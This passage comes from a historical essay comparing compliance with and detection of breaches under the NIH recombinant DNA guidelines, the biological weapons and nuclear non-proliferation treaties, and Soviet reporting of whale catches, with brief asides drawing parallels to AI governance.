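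The scientists said they had made an honest mistake and corrected it by consulting a senior NIH official, destroying the bacteria and cloning the gene again with pMB9 once NIH allowed it. They argued that any danger lay in live bacteria, not in purified DNA. They were also right about pBR322, which tests in May 1977 found to be among the safest options available when used in weakened bacteria. The guidelines had therefore pushed Ullrich towards a plasmid that was less safe and less effective.

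### What the Senate heard and what a lawsuit found

Nicholas Wade first reported the story in *Science*. The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Violations* (1977) then reported that other scientists were asking how the UCSF team had worked so fast under the guidelines when a Harvard group was taking considerably longer on similar experiments.

A Senate subcommittee held hearings on the matter in November, published as *Regulation of recombinant DNA research* (1978). Its chairman, Adlai Stevenson III, questioned Rutter and Boyer about the events step by step and established that the university's committee had not been told for months. He warned them that if Congress now legislated, they would have brought it on their colleagues. Rutter told the senators that commercial interests had not motivated the use of pBR322 and that the team's patent application did not rest on work with it. NIH and UCSF also investigated,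 and neither took further action.

Lilly uncovered much more after the University of California sued it in 1990 for infringing the university's insulin patents. The company obtained the team's notebooks and correspondence, including identical registered letters that Rutter and Goodman had sent each other in March 1977, stating that they had chosen to keep the purified DNA. After a call to Genentech that month, Goodman had written, "Lay low. Not approved. Can't apply for patent yet."

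Lilly's expert witness was Walter Gilbert, who had led the rival team at Harvard. He compared the DNA fragments in the Science paper with those in Ullrich's notes and found that three of the paper's fragments began and ended at exactly the same points as fragments cloned in pBR322. A fourth also matched the pBR322 data. Gilbert was hardly neutral, but Ullrich and the university's own expert agreed that the fourth match was unlikely to be due to chance.

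In 1995 the trial judge found that the team, driven by commercial interests, had knowingly kept using its pBR322 results, and that the paper and the patent application drew on them. The judge also found that Rutter had not been candid with the Senate, and did not believe Rutter and Goodman's testimony that they had destroyed all the cloned DNA. The university appealed. Lourie (1997), in *The Regents of the University of California v. Eli Lilly and Company*, reversed the ruling that the team's conduct made the patents unenforceable, because a patent examiner would not have cared which plasmid the team used. He did not overturn the finding that the team had used pBR322, writing that the plasmid "appears to have been used".

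### How much competition explains

The first mistake looks like the kind of breach that Chayes and Chayes thought typical, caused more by unclear rules and overstretched officials than by calculation. Competition probably made it more likely, since a team in less of a hurry might have phoned NIH before starting. Cook-Deegan contrasts the hour-by-hour race between the laboratories with the NIH committee's quarterly meetings. A team that had just missed a certification could expect to wait months while its rivals worked.

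Competition better explains what came later. By 4 February Ullrich had the clones, and setting them aside would have meant starting again with another plasmid. By mid-March Goodman was discussing the result with two companies and asking what they would pay for it. If the court's findings are correct, those involved knew the rule and kept the benefit of breaking it.

But Gilbert's team at Harvard was in the same race, and nobody has shown that it broke the guidelines. UCSF had an unusual opportunity to break them, because pBR322 came from a laboratory on its own campus. The city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, had its own moratorium on recombinant DNA research until early 1977, so the Harvard group may have been slower for reasons other than obeying the guidelines. Competition wasn't enough by itself to make every laboratory cheat, and three teams are too few to estimate how much it raised the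 odds.

Scientists who feared a strict law had a strong reason to follow the guidelines, but also a reason to keep quiet once somebody had broken them. On 17 March 1977, about when Rutter was speaking to Stetten, NIH's director Donald Fredrickson was testifying before the House Subcommittee on Health and the Environment (1977), which was considering several bills to regulate the research. Fredrickson wanted to keep the rules flexible. Cook-Deegan thinks that news of the breach that spring might have wrecked his strategy and produced a stricter law.

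### The first penalties

Charles Thomas of Harvard Medical School was the first scientist to lose funding under the guidelines. He had served on the committee that developed them but openly called the dangers imaginary. Soon after the UCSF story appeared, an environmental group discovered that NIH had no formal agreement on file for his experiments, and NIH suspended his recombinant DNA grants for five months. Investigators then concluded that his laboratory had followed the containment rules throughout and that Thomas, Harvard and NIH shared the blame for the missing paperwork. They also found that he had misled Harvard's safety committee to hurry its approval of his laboratory. Other scientists could have drawn the unfortunate lesson that keeping quiet was safer than speaking out, since NIH took no action against the UCSF team, which had kept quiet.

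A more serious case followed in 1980. Martin Cline, a blood specialist at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), wanted to treat inherited blood diseases by inserting working genes into patients' bone marrow cells. He applied to UCLA's human subjects committee in May 1979. He was anxious to keep his ideas from competitors and resisted outside review, but then agreed to it on the condition that he could reject direct rivals as reviewers. All four reviewers judged the experiment premature.

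In July 1980, while UCLA was still deliberating, Cline treated a woman in Israel and a sixteen-year-old girl in Italy. He had told the Israeli hospital, and according to Cook-Deegan both patients, that he would not use recombinant DNA, but he did. His promise had mattered to the hospital's approval. UCLA's committee rejected his proposal days later. Rumours spread among blood researchers, and an NIH ethicist phoned Cline, who denied everything. NIH wrote to UCLA on 8 September, and the Los Angeles Times published the story in October.

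The Departmental Appeals Board's *UCLA School of Medicine, DAB No. 340 (1982)* summarises a letter in which Cline defended himself. He wrote that UCLA's committee had been slow and lacked expertise and confidentiality. He argued that the guidelines led to worse experiments, and that recombinant DNA was more likely to work and no riskier than the alternative. The board answered that flaws in the review process did not excuse bypassing it, and that a scientist could not justify taking an unreviewed risk by pointing out afterwards that it had caused no harm.

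NIH withheld $162,283 from one of Cline's grants and attached conditions to others. It also required reviewers of his future applications to see the report on his case. He resigned as head of his department. In August 1982 the board upheld the penalty. According to its decision, Cline could still apply for NIH funding, although the National Academies' timeline says he was barred from it. The board also noted in passing that, six years after the guidelines began, NIH had no set procedure for considering violations when deciding whether to continue a grant.

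The Cline case shows that NIH could impose a damaging penalty. It is weaker evidence about the recombinant DNA guidelines, because Cline's worst offences were against the separate rules protecting human subjects, which researchers already took very seriously.

The four dates for the guidelines therefore come from the UCSF case. The rule took effect on 23 June 1976. The first serious breach began in late January 1977 and became a knowing one on 4 February. NIH's responsible office discovered it on 9 September, although Stetten had known something since March. As far as anyone knows, voluntary compliance lasted seven months, and the office took about another seven to discover the breach. The closest thing to a repair was NIH's first revision of the guidelines, on 22 December 1978. By 1980 the revised guidelines covered all recombinant DNA research sponsored by any institution with NIH support,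 whoever paid for the experiment.

### Companies, and rules that grew lighter

Companies without NIH funding could legally ignore the guidelines. Cook-Deegan reports that privately funded researchers followed them anyway, though nobody could be sure because company laboratories had no inspectors.

The NIH guidelines were easy for companies to follow. A company researcher named Wiegand, quoted in Fornell's *Letter from G. Willard Fornell to Norman J. Letker* (1977), preferred recombinant DNA to the infectious agents that drug companies already handled, because its risks were hypothetical. The drug company Abbott planned to use a weakened strain of bacteria that NIH had certified, and could get it from the scientist who had developed it. Ignoring the guidelines could have hurt the companies, because Congress was considering laws that would have covered industry and several local governments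 had imposed moratoria. Goodman's note after the Genentech call suggests that an uncertified plasmid was awkward even in dealings with a company the guidelines didn't bind. These firms were also adopting rules that a government agency had written and could change, unlike AI companies that write their own safety pledges.

Meanwhile, the case for strict rules grew weaker. Scientists showed that bacteria exchange genes in nature, and tests of the weakened strains were reassuring. The bills in Congress failed, partly because of this evidence and partly because scientists lobbied hard against them. NIH amended the guidelines five times between December 1978 and November 1980 and relaxed them rapidly in the early 1980s. Yi (2025) finds that by the late 1970s arguments over patents, competition and the burden of regulation were increasingly overshadowing safety concerns.

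NIH relaxed its rules as the commercial value of gene splicing grew, so companies had less to gain by breaking them. If the evidence had pointed to more danger instead of less, NIH would have had to tighten the rules just as the industry became valuable, and its record at UCSF gives little reason to think it could have enforced them.

No one traced an outbreak to a laboratory's recombinant bacteria. The UCSF scientists thought pBR322 was safe and turned out to be right, so they are a poor guide to how people behave when they believe a breach could kill them. NIH's recombinant DNA office needed more than seven months and a journalist's phone call to learn that a laboratory it funded had used a forbidden plasmid. The delay did no damage because the plasmid was harmless, but a dangerous organism would have had those months to spread.

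## The biological and nuclear weapons treaties, one without inspectors and one with them

In 1974, while American biologists were putting off risky gene-splicing experiments, the Soviet government was secretly building up a programme to apply the same techniques to germ warfare. Two years earlier, it had signed the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), which opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in March 1975. The BWC bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but provides no inspectors. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since March 1970, does provide them. Comparing the two treaties can help show how much inspectors matter, although other differences between them complicate the comparison.

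### A ban with nobody to check it

President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in November 1969, and Britain, which had already given up its own, proposed a treaty. According to Leitenberg's *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, the British draft banned research as well as weapons and provided for on-site verification. The Soviet Union opposed the proposal until 1971. Soviet and American negotiators then settled the final text, dropping the research ban and on-site verification. A government that suspected a breach could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

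Even with inspectors, breaches would have been hard to recognise. CBW Events' *The BWC Working Group* (2026), a daily report on the current talks, explains that the treaty uses a "general purpose criterion". A state may keep dangerous organisms only in types and quantities that fit a permitted purpose, such as making vaccines. Because the ban depends on purpose, it covers even organisms that nobody has discovered yet, but an inspector would have to judge what a laboratory is for as well as what is in it.

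Soviet leaders had decided to break the treaty before they signed it. Leitenberg reports that at the end of 1971 the Communist Party's Central Committee approved a massive expansion of the biological weapons programme, which dated from 1928. The programme grew to between 40 and 50 research and production sites, many of them under Biopreparat, a new organisation that posed as civilian. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, adds that officials kept it more secret than the nuclear programme because only the biological weapons were about to become illegal.

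The gene-splicing guidelines lasted seven months before the first known violation. The Soviet Union never voluntarily complied with the biological weapons treaty, and the other parties had no right to carry out inspections.

### The Sverdlovsk outbreak

In April and May 1979, anthrax killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk, a city of 1.2 million about 1,400 kilometres east of Moscow. Reports reached the Western press early the next year. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, while American agencies suspected a leak from a military microbiology facility in the city.

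The biologist Matthew Meselson repeatedly asked Moscow to let independent scientists investigate. Instead, two Soviet physicians came to the United States in 1988 and described 96 cases, which they attributed to infected animals. Meselson and three future co-authors heard them and thought their case was plausible but needed more evidence.

Meselson's team reached the city in June 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed. Local medical officials told them that the KGB had confiscated the hospital records. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) describes how the team reconstructed the epidemic from other evidence. They used a list of the dead that the Russian government kept to compensate families, pathologists' notes on 42 autopsies, and the gravestones in the part of a cemetery set aside for the victims. They also interviewed survivors and the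 relatives and friends of the dead. They identified 77 patients in all.

They could work out where 66 of these people had probably spent the daytime in the first week of April. Fifty-seven had been in a narrow strip about four kilometres long, running from the military facility to the southern edge of the city, and another three lived there. Five men who lived and worked elsewhere had attended army reserve classes inside the strip, beginning on Monday 2 April. Airport weather records showed that the wind blew along the strip for most of that day and hardly ever again that month. Farther out on the same line, livestock had died of anthrax in six villages, one 50 kilometres from the facility.

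Contaminated meat would not have caused cases along the path of the wind, and Meselson and colleagues concluded that anthrax had escaped into the air from the military facility that Monday. Their evidence did not show what the anthrax was for, and the facility's officials maintained that they had been working on a vaccine. The leak killed dozens of people in a large city, but that had not been enough to expose the programme. The study did disprove the Soviet cover story, but this took fifteen years and was possible only because the Soviet Union had collapsed.

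### Defectors and denials

The decisive evidence came from Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, who defected to Britain in late October 1989. He described the whole system to British officials, who told the Americans.

*Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) includes translated Kremlin documents that show what happened next in Moscow. In January 1990 the Foreign Ministry proposed telling the West that Sverdlovsk was under investigation and exchanging some information. Defence Minister Dmitri Yazov objected that an exchange would contradict all the earlier Soviet claims never to have had biological weapons. The Foreign Ministry backed down the next day. In May the British and American ambassadors delivered a formal protest. In August Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze met the US Secretary of State, James Baker, with talking points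 that included the sentence "We have no biological weapons."

Leitenberg counts as many as fifteen occasions between May 1990 and July 1991 on which Western leaders and officials pressed Moscow to close the programme. They failed each time, although Politburo documents show that the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, knew about it. This counts against Chayes and Chayes's view that near-certain discovery deters a deliberate violator, because the Soviet Union continued the programme after the West had discovered it.

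Yazov's objection suggests one reason. Every year of lying had made a confession more embarrassing, so a government that might have preferred to stop could not easily say so. The Western governments also had much else to settle with Gorbachev, including the future of Germany, and raised the matter privately. They had the evidence but were unwilling to punish the Soviet Union much.

Moscow did not admit that the programme had existed until early 1992, when Boris Yeltsin, the leader of newly independent Russia, conceded it under American pressure. Yeltsin had been the Communist Party chief of the Sverdlovsk region during the outbreak. He ordered an end to the programme in April. That September, Deputy Foreign Minister Grigory Berdennikov told reporters that the activities had run "from 1946 until March of 1992", according to the Los Angeles Times (1992).

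American officials doubted that Yeltsin controlled his generals. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Concerned as Russia Balks on Germ Vow* reported that they suspected officers had hidden parts of the programme from him. Their main complaint was that Russia had not properly accounted for Biopreparat.

### Visits by consent

Russia, Britain and the United States agreed on a substitute for inspections in September 1992. In their joint statement, reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, Russia reported that it had halved the staff of its military biological programmes and closed its testing facility. It also agreed to let British and American experts visit any non-military biological site. *The Trilateral Agreement* (Verification Yearbook, 2002) gives a detailed history of what followed.

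The experts visited four Russian sites in October 1993 and January 1994. At three of them they saw signs of work since 1975 that did not fit a civilian purpose, such as large-scale production in buildings hardened against attack and safety precautions stricter than the current work needed. They found no conclusive proof, because every site could also have served peaceful purposes. Russia insisted on defining a site by its legal boundaries, so when two organisations shared a location, the visitors could enter only one unless they gave up a visit somewhere else.

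Russia demanded visits in return. Its teams went to two sites owned by the American drug company Pfizer, which let them in only after Vice-President Al Gore intervened. One was a dilapidated plant from the 1940s. The visits probably put no trade secrets at risk, but they alarmed the American drug industry.

Then the talks turned to Russia's military sites and stalled. In April 1996 the Russian foreign minister wrote to the US Secretary of State about the process and got no reply. Leitenberg says the three main military facilities have remained closed.

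Verification Yearbook nevertheless describes the agreement as a significant achievement. The visits confirmed what Pasechnik had said about the sites, and Russia dismantled some equipment. But the visitors had relied on defectors and satellite images to know where to go and which explanations to doubt. Without that information, they would have learned much less from a few days inside a laboratory.

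### The protocol of 2001 and the current talks

During the 1990s the BWC's members negotiated a protocol that would have added declarations and inspections to the treaty. The United States rejected it in July 2001. American officials argued that inspections would endanger defensive research and business secrets without catching a determined cheat. According to Zanders, Hart and Kuhlau (2002), in *Chemical and biological weapon developments and arms control*, governments knew that the United States disliked the draft, but few expected it to reject the negotiating format as well.

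Verification Yearbook names the drug industry's reaction to the Russian visits as a contributing factor. If that is right, Soviet cheating damaged the regime both by breaking its rules and by prompting an investigation that turned an influential industry against inspections that might have caught the next offender.

Members of the biological weapons treaty are supposed to submit annual declarations about their laboratories and past programmes, but nobody has the authority to check them. CBW Events (2025) counted a record 117 declarations in 2025, from a membership of nearly 190 states.

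A working group that the members set up in 2022 has been trying to strengthen the biological weapons treaty, and it decides by consensus. By the end of August 2026, delegations had agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5 percent of the text of its report, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). Iran and Russia had raised objections in recent sessions, and the American delegation had questioned the phrase "legally-binding" in the passage on verification. Some of the hardest arguments are about trade, because importing countries want to be able to challenge refusals to export biological materials and equipment. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) also describes export controls as deeply contested.

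The group's last session is due to run from 7 to 11 December 2026, before a review conference in 2027. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned in August that without agreement "the whole process risks imploding". Even full agreement would not provide any inspectors. The report would establish one body to advise on science and another to promote cooperation, but the members agree only that the 2027 conference should set up another working group to discuss verification.

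### Checking what a state declares

The NPT lets the five countries that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 keep their arsenals for the time being. All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and must accept safeguards, which are inspections run by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Some people would like to model an agency for AI on the IAEA.

Safeguards work much like a financial audit. A state declares how much nuclear material it has and where. Inspectors measure samples of it, put seals on containers, install cameras and compare the results with the state's accounts. They aim to detect the loss of enough material for one bomb in time for other countries to react.

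An audit of this kind tests whether a declaration is correct, meaning that the declared material is where the state says it is, but not whether it is complete, meaning that the state has declared all of its material. In the angling club, the warden would count the trout in each cooler but not check the boot of the car for undeclared fish.

The limits on inspections came more from practice than from law. The standard safeguards agreement, which the IAEA drew up in the early 1970s, covers all the material in a state's peaceful nuclear activities, declared or not. It also lets the agency ask for a "special inspection" when routine visits don't provide enough information. But countries with large nuclear industries, such as West Germany and Japan, did not want inspectors moving freely through their plants. Routine inspections therefore covered only agreed points in declared facilities, and for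 two decades the agency never used a special inspection to search for a hidden site.

### Iraq, 1991

Iraq accepted safeguards in 1972. Inspectors visited its nuclear research centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, roughly twice a year and found the declared reactor fuel in place. After Israel bombed an unfinished reactor there in 1981, Iraq secretly began trying to enrich uranium. Some of the work took place at Tuwaitha, in buildings that were not on the inspectors' route.

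Inspectors discovered Iraq's enrichment programme only because Iraq lost a war. After a coalition drove its army out of Kuwait in 1991, the Security Council required Iraq to let inspectors go wherever they wanted. The inspectors used information from a defector and from satellites to decide where to start. In June, a team photographed lorries carrying enrichment equipment away from a military base while Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots. Iraq admitted to the programme in July.

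Inspectors learned of a more alarming plan in 1995, when Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected. Soon after invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq had started a crash programme to make a bomb from its declared reactor fuel, which the inspectors were counting. Iraq meant to finish before the outside world could respond, and preparations were under way when the bombing began in January 1991. This attempted breakout came when the defection condition predicts one, because a government that expected a war within months had much to gain from a bomb and little future cooperation to lose.

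The first deployment of nuclear safeguards lasted about 21 years. For much of that time, the safeguards did some harm as well as good, because the clean reports on Iraq gave other governments a reason not to worry.

### North Korea, 1992–1993

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but did not bring a safeguards agreement into force until April 1992, years after the deadline. In May it declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium from spent reactor fuel on a single occasion in 1990.

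This time the inspectors looked for plutonium beyond the declared amount. They wiped surfaces inside the plant and had laboratories analyse the dust. Plutonium changes measurably as it ages, and the traces indicated that North Korea had separated plutonium several times between 1989 and 1991. The plutonium it presented also did not match the waste it presented. North Korea had evidently made more plutonium than it had declared, though nobody could tell whether the difference was a few grams or several kilograms.

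American satellite photographs showed two sites near the plant that looked like hidden waste stores. Inspectors might have answered the question by testing waste from them, but North Korea said the sites were military and refused access. In February 1993 the IAEA demanded a special inspection, and on 12 March North Korea announced that it was leaving the treaty.

The inspectors had caught a false declaration within months, but the regime had no means of acting on it. The Security Council only called on North Korea to reconsider its withdrawal. North Korea suspended the withdrawal in June, a day before it would have taken effect, but still kept the inspectors out of the two sites. In 1994 it unloaded the fuel from its reactor in a way that destroyed much of the evidence about past production. An agreement with the United States that October froze the reactor in return for fuel oil and a promise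 of two power stations, and put off the disputed inspections for years. The deal broke down in 2002. North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

### The repair, step by step

The IAEA's governing board began with powers the agency already had. In February 1992 it confirmed that special inspections could extend to undeclared places. It also asked states to submit the designs of a new nuclear plant as soon as they decided to build one. States had previously normally submitted them about six months before nuclear material arrived, when a plant might be nearly finished.

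The agency then began to use intelligence from member states. It owns no spy satellites, and many members feared that relying on American ones would make it a tool of American policy. But when the board met about North Korea in February 1993, officials showed it American satellite photographs. The agency has since combined this kind of intelligence with commercial satellite images, trade data and published research.

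In 1993 the agency also began reviewing the whole safeguards system. It concluded that inspectors could already take environmental samples, like the wipes from North Korea, wherever they had a right to be. It made sampling a regular part of inspections from the mid-1990s.

Other changes required states to accept new obligations. The board approved the Additional Protocol, a model for these obligations, in May 1997. A state that adopts it has to describe its entire nuclear industry, including uranium mines, research that uses no nuclear material, and factories that make enrichment equipment. It must also list every building on a nuclear site, which would have included the buildings that inspectors passed by at Tuwaitha. Inspectors can ask to see a location on 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already on the site, and can take samples there.

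Each state decides whether to sign. By 2025 more than 140 had brought a protocol into force, but Argentina, Brazil and Egypt, which all have significant nuclear activities, had not.

South Korea provides some evidence that the protocol changes behaviour. Soon after the protocol took effect there in 2004, the government disclosed that scientists had enriched a tiny amount of uranium in 2000 without declaring it. The breach was minor, and South Korea, a friendly democracy with little to hide, was an easier test than Iran. An opposition group, not the IAEA, revealed Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz in 2002, though environmental samples later contradicted parts of Iran's account of its work.

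Iran's case also shows that the agency cannot compel a state to keep applying the protocol. Iran signed it in 2003 and applied it voluntarily, stopped in 2006 after the agency's board reported Iran to the Security Council, resumed in 2016 as part of a nuclear deal, and stopped again in 2021. A state can thus suspend cooperation just when other governments most want inspections. It can also refuse a special inspection, as North Korea did. The agency has not demanded one since, even after Syria allowed a single visit in 2008 to the remains of a suspected reactor and then refused further visits. The agency can only report a violator to the Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can block a penalty. Any member may also leave the treaty on three months' notice, under a "supreme interests" clause like those in the Cold War arms control agreements.

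| Case | Rule in force | First serious breach | Discovery | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet biological weapons | March 1975 | March 1975, under a plan approved in 1971 | October 1989, after suspicions from 1980 | None |
| Iraq's nuclear programme | 1972 | Early 1980s | June–July 1991 | May 1997 |
| North Korea's plutonium | April 1992 | May 1992 | Later in 1992 | May 1997, but never applied there |

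### How much difference did inspectors make?

The dates suggest that inspectors can speed up detection, but not in every case. The BWC had no inspectors, and the Soviet breach went unproven for more than fourteen years, while inspectors looking for undeclared material caught North Korea within months. Iraq, however, hid its programme from inspectors for most of a decade. If BWC inspectors had visited only declared vaccine plants, the Soviet Union could probably have shown them some without revealing its weapons programme.

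The treaties also made different demands on the Soviet Union. The BWC required it to give up a whole class of weapon, but the NPT let it keep thousands of nuclear warheads and did not oblige it to admit inspectors. The Soviet Union never faced the kind of nuclear safeguards that Iraq and North Korea did, so its conduct under the BWC cannot show what such safeguards would have achieved.

For many other countries, the NPT was a shallow treaty in Downs and colleagues' sense, because they had no plans for a bomb. Several that had the means to build one relied on American protection. South Korea and Taiwan both pursued nuclear weapons in the 1970s and gave up mainly because the United States threatened to withdraw its support. Inspectors helped to confirm that they had stopped, but the security guarantee gave Washington its leverage. Iraq had no such protector, and North Korea was losing its own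 as the Soviet Union collapsed. No country could have offered the Soviet Union such a guarantee.

A different explanation is that Moscow broke the BWC because it thought Washington was breaking it too. The United States had encouraged this belief. From 1965 the FBI and the US Army fed Soviet intelligence false information about American chemical and biological weapons research. After Nixon ended the biological programme, a double agent told the Soviets that it was continuing in secret. Other parts of the US government learned of the operation only in 1971 and stopped it by the middle of that year. Leitenberg and Zilinskas call the operation "a horrendous mistake" in their history of the Soviet programme, which is excerpted in FAS's *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*.

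The timing fits, since Zilinskas places the Soviet decision between 1969 and 1971. He also thinks that General Yefim Smirnov, who ran the existing programme, probably used the supposed American deceit to win over officers who considered biological weapons useless. But Smirnov had his own reasons to want a larger programme, as did Yuri Ovchinnikov, a leading biologist who hoped that military money would bring genetic engineering to the Soviet Union's backward laboratories. The Central Committee papers that Leitenberg has seen date from 1986 onwards and never mention the false information. The surviving evidence doesn't show whether suspicion of the United States was a real cause or a convenient argument.

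Inspectors might have done the most good in the United States, if the Soviet suspicion of a secret American programme was sincere. If Soviet officials had toured the closed American plants in 1972, they would have found it harder to believe in such a programme, and a government tempted to defect out of fear needs that reassurance. A Soviet team did visit in December 1991 and saw decaying bunkers and derelict filling lines, but its government still claimed that the Americans had a mothballed capability. By then, though, Moscow wanted something to counter the Western accusations, so the visitors may not have been reporting what they believed.

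Biological work is also easier to hide than nuclear work. Making material for a nuclear bomb takes distinctive facilities and leaves traces that inspectors can date, whereas a vaccine factory and a weapons factory can look much the same. After 1991, inspectors in Iraq had sweeping powers to investigate both kinds of weapon. They exposed the nuclear programme in about three months, but Iraq did not admit to producing biological weapons until July 1995, after inspectors had pieced together its suspicious imports. The comparison is rough, because separate teams did the work and some nuclear secrets also stayed hidden until 1995, but it suggests that inspectors with the same powers take longer to uncover a biological programme.

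CBW Events notes that biological weapons have not spread widely in the half-century since the BWC took effect, though many people had feared they would. The stigma the treaty attached to them may have helped, and so may the doubts about their military value that Smirnov had to overcome. Some programmes may also have stayed hidden, as the Soviet one did.

Inspectors would probably have made the Soviet programme smaller and more expensive without preventing it. A few laboratories are easier to disguise than 40 or 50 sites with large production halls, and the visitors of 1993 and 1994 noticed features that the official explanations did not cover. But those visitors had the defector Pasechnik's account to guide them. Inspectors in 1975 would have had no such help, and under a treaty like the NPT they would have needed Soviet consent to enter any undeclared site.

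## Whaling quotas and tanker discharges, two rules that relied on captains' reports

Soviet whaling fleets sailed with an inspector on board, as an international convention required, but he was a Soviet official paid by the ministry that ran the whaling industry. In the same years, governments that wanted to keep oil off their beaches relied on tanker captains to limit what they pumped overboard. Both sets of rules applied far out at sea, where the only witnesses usually worked for the ship. The oil rules became much easier to enforce once governments also told owners what to build into their ships.

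### One catch limit for every fleet

Fifteen nations signed the International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling in December 1946, and it took effect on 10 November 1948. Its members met as the International Whaling Commission (IWC), which fixed hunting seasons and areas. The rules protected some species completely, including right whales, and banned the killing of calves, nursing mothers and whales below a minimum length.

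In the Antarctic, the IWC set a limit on the total catch, measured in "blue whale units". One unit was a blue whale, two fin whales, two and a half humpbacks or six sei whales, because each of these quantities yielded about the same amount of oil. A fleet could catch whichever of these species it found, however rare. The convention also forbade the IWC to divide the limit among countries, so the fleets raced one another for the largest share. The five main Antarctic whaling countries eventually agreed on shares outside the IWC, which gave the Soviet Union 20 percent.

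Enforcement depended on self-reporting. Each country sent the number, species, sex, length and location of its catch to a statistical bureau in Norway. Small catcher boats brought whales to factory ships, where crews cut them up. Each factory ship had to carry an inspector, but his own government appointed him. According to Ivashchenko and Clapham's *Too Much Is Never Enough*, a country could report its own infractions but had no procedure for reporting anyone else's.

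### What the Soviet fleets killed

Historians and biologists have since reconstructed the true Soviet catch from secret industry reports, surviving records and interviews with former whalers. The totals below, from Ivashchenko and Clapham, cover the Antarctic fleets from 1946 to 1986 and the North Pacific fleets from 1948 to 1979.

| Catch | Reported | Killed |
|---|---|---|
| Antarctic humpbacks | 2,710 | 48,721 |
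| Antarctic sperm whales | 74,834 | 116,147 |
| Southern right whales | 4 | 3,368 |
| Antarctic fin whales | 52,931 | 44,960 |
| All whales, Antarctic fleets | 185,768 | 338,336 |
| All whales, North Pacific | 169,615 | 194,177 |

Across both oceans, the Soviet Union killed about 177,000 more whales than it reported. The North Pacific figure is less certain because it includes an estimate of 4,000 sperm whales for three years with missing records. In the Antarctic, humpbacks suffered most, with the fleets killing 18 for each one they reported. The fleets took almost 25,000 humpbacks in two seasons, from 1959 to 1961, and shore stations in Australia and New Zealand had to close because they could no longer find enough whales.

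The fleets also broke the rules on where they could hunt. In November 1966 one fleet entered the Arabian Sea and killed 238 humpbacks in ten days. Clapham and Ivashchenko note in *A Whale of a Deception* that almost all the catches on that voyage through the north-western Indian Ocean were illegal.

### How they falsified the figures

The first record of each whale was usually accurate. *Soviet Illegal Whaling* (Ivashchenko, Clapham and Brownell, 2011) describes a "whale passport" on which crews and scientists recorded each whale's species, length, sex, position and condition. They had no need to lie on this form, because the Soviet government classified it as secret.

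The inspector and an officer called the Engineer of Whaling then "cleaned" the figures every day or week. They deleted calves, nursing mothers and whales caught in closed areas, and either deleted protected species or recorded them as legal ones. In 1967, inspectors on one North Pacific fleet described how a blue whale was recorded as a fin whale and a right whale as two humpbacks. This helps to explain why the Soviet Union reported more fin whales than it killed, since it needed legal whales to account for its oil and meat. At the end of the season, the ministry in Moscow combined the fleets' figures and made sure the total stayed within the quota.

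Whaling fleets might add half a metre or a metre to the recorded length of a whale slightly below the minimum. Because they calculated their production from standard tables of length and weight, this also overstated the tonnes produced. To balance the accounts, they sometimes recorded a large whale as shorter than it was. The published data then showed a suspiciously large number of whales just above the minimum length.

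False reports also led the IWC to make a bad rule. Soviet fleets in the North Pacific were killing large numbers of small female sperm whales but reporting most of them as males. The IWC concluded that whalers were taking too many males, so it lowered the minimum length from 11.6 to 9.2 metres to encourage them to take females instead. This weakened protection for females, which the Soviet fleets had already depleted.

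Regulations required research institutes to destroy the whale passports after a few months. Dmitry Tormosov, a biologist who had also served as a whaling inspector, secretly kept more than 57,000 of them, covering one fleet's fifteen years of whaling. In November 1993 Alexey Yablokov, an adviser to President Yeltsin, told a conference of marine mammal scientists about the illegal catches. In *The Truth About Soviet Whaling*, a memoir by the Soviet whale biologist Berzin, the editors likened the speech to a national confession.

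### Others suspected but kept quiet

People in the industry had been suspicious for about forty years. In the early 1950s foreign whalers saw Soviet crews hunting out of season, and the British whaler H. K. Salvesen tried to organise a boycott of the IWC's 1954 meeting in Moscow. At meetings in Norway in 1960, participants accused the Soviet Union of supporting strict limits because it ignored them while its competitors complied.

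Scientists had better evidence that the Soviet catch reports were unreliable. In the 1960s the IWC asked three independent experts to assess the Antarctic whale populations. They found that catches per day of hunting and average whale lengths were falling in every other country's data, while the Soviet figures followed no sensible pattern. A Soviet fleet captain, Alexei Solyanik, privately advised one of the experts, Sidney Holt, not to waste much time on the Soviet figures. Soviet fleets also returned two metal tags that researchers had fired into humpbacks, claiming to have found one in a sperm whale and the other in a fin whale.

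None of this led to a formal accusation. Ivashchenko and Clapham report that Norway feared the Soviet Union would abandon the agreements if anyone accused it openly. The suspicious governments also had little idea how extensive the cheating was. They may have thought a member who cheated a little was better than one who left, which would have been reasonable if the cheating had been small.

Some of them had their own reasons to avoid scrutiny. Japanese coastal stations falsified their records of sperm whales and Bryde's whales, and were still falsifying the Bryde's whale records after the IWC's moratorium on commercial whaling took effect in 1986. Former Soviet scientists believed that Japan's ocean-going fleets had cheated too, but there is less evidence for this.

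### Targets, bonuses and wasted whales

The defection condition treats the party that breaks a rule as one decision-maker weighing a gain against a risk. It is hard to see what the Soviet Union as a country gained from breaking the whaling rules. Crews often stripped off the blubber and threw the rest of the whale overboard, and some carcasses arrived so rotten that the crews measured them and dumped them whole. Pacific Standard's *The Most Senseless Environmental Crime of the 20th Century* contrasts the slaughter with poaching or illegal logging, which people do for profit.

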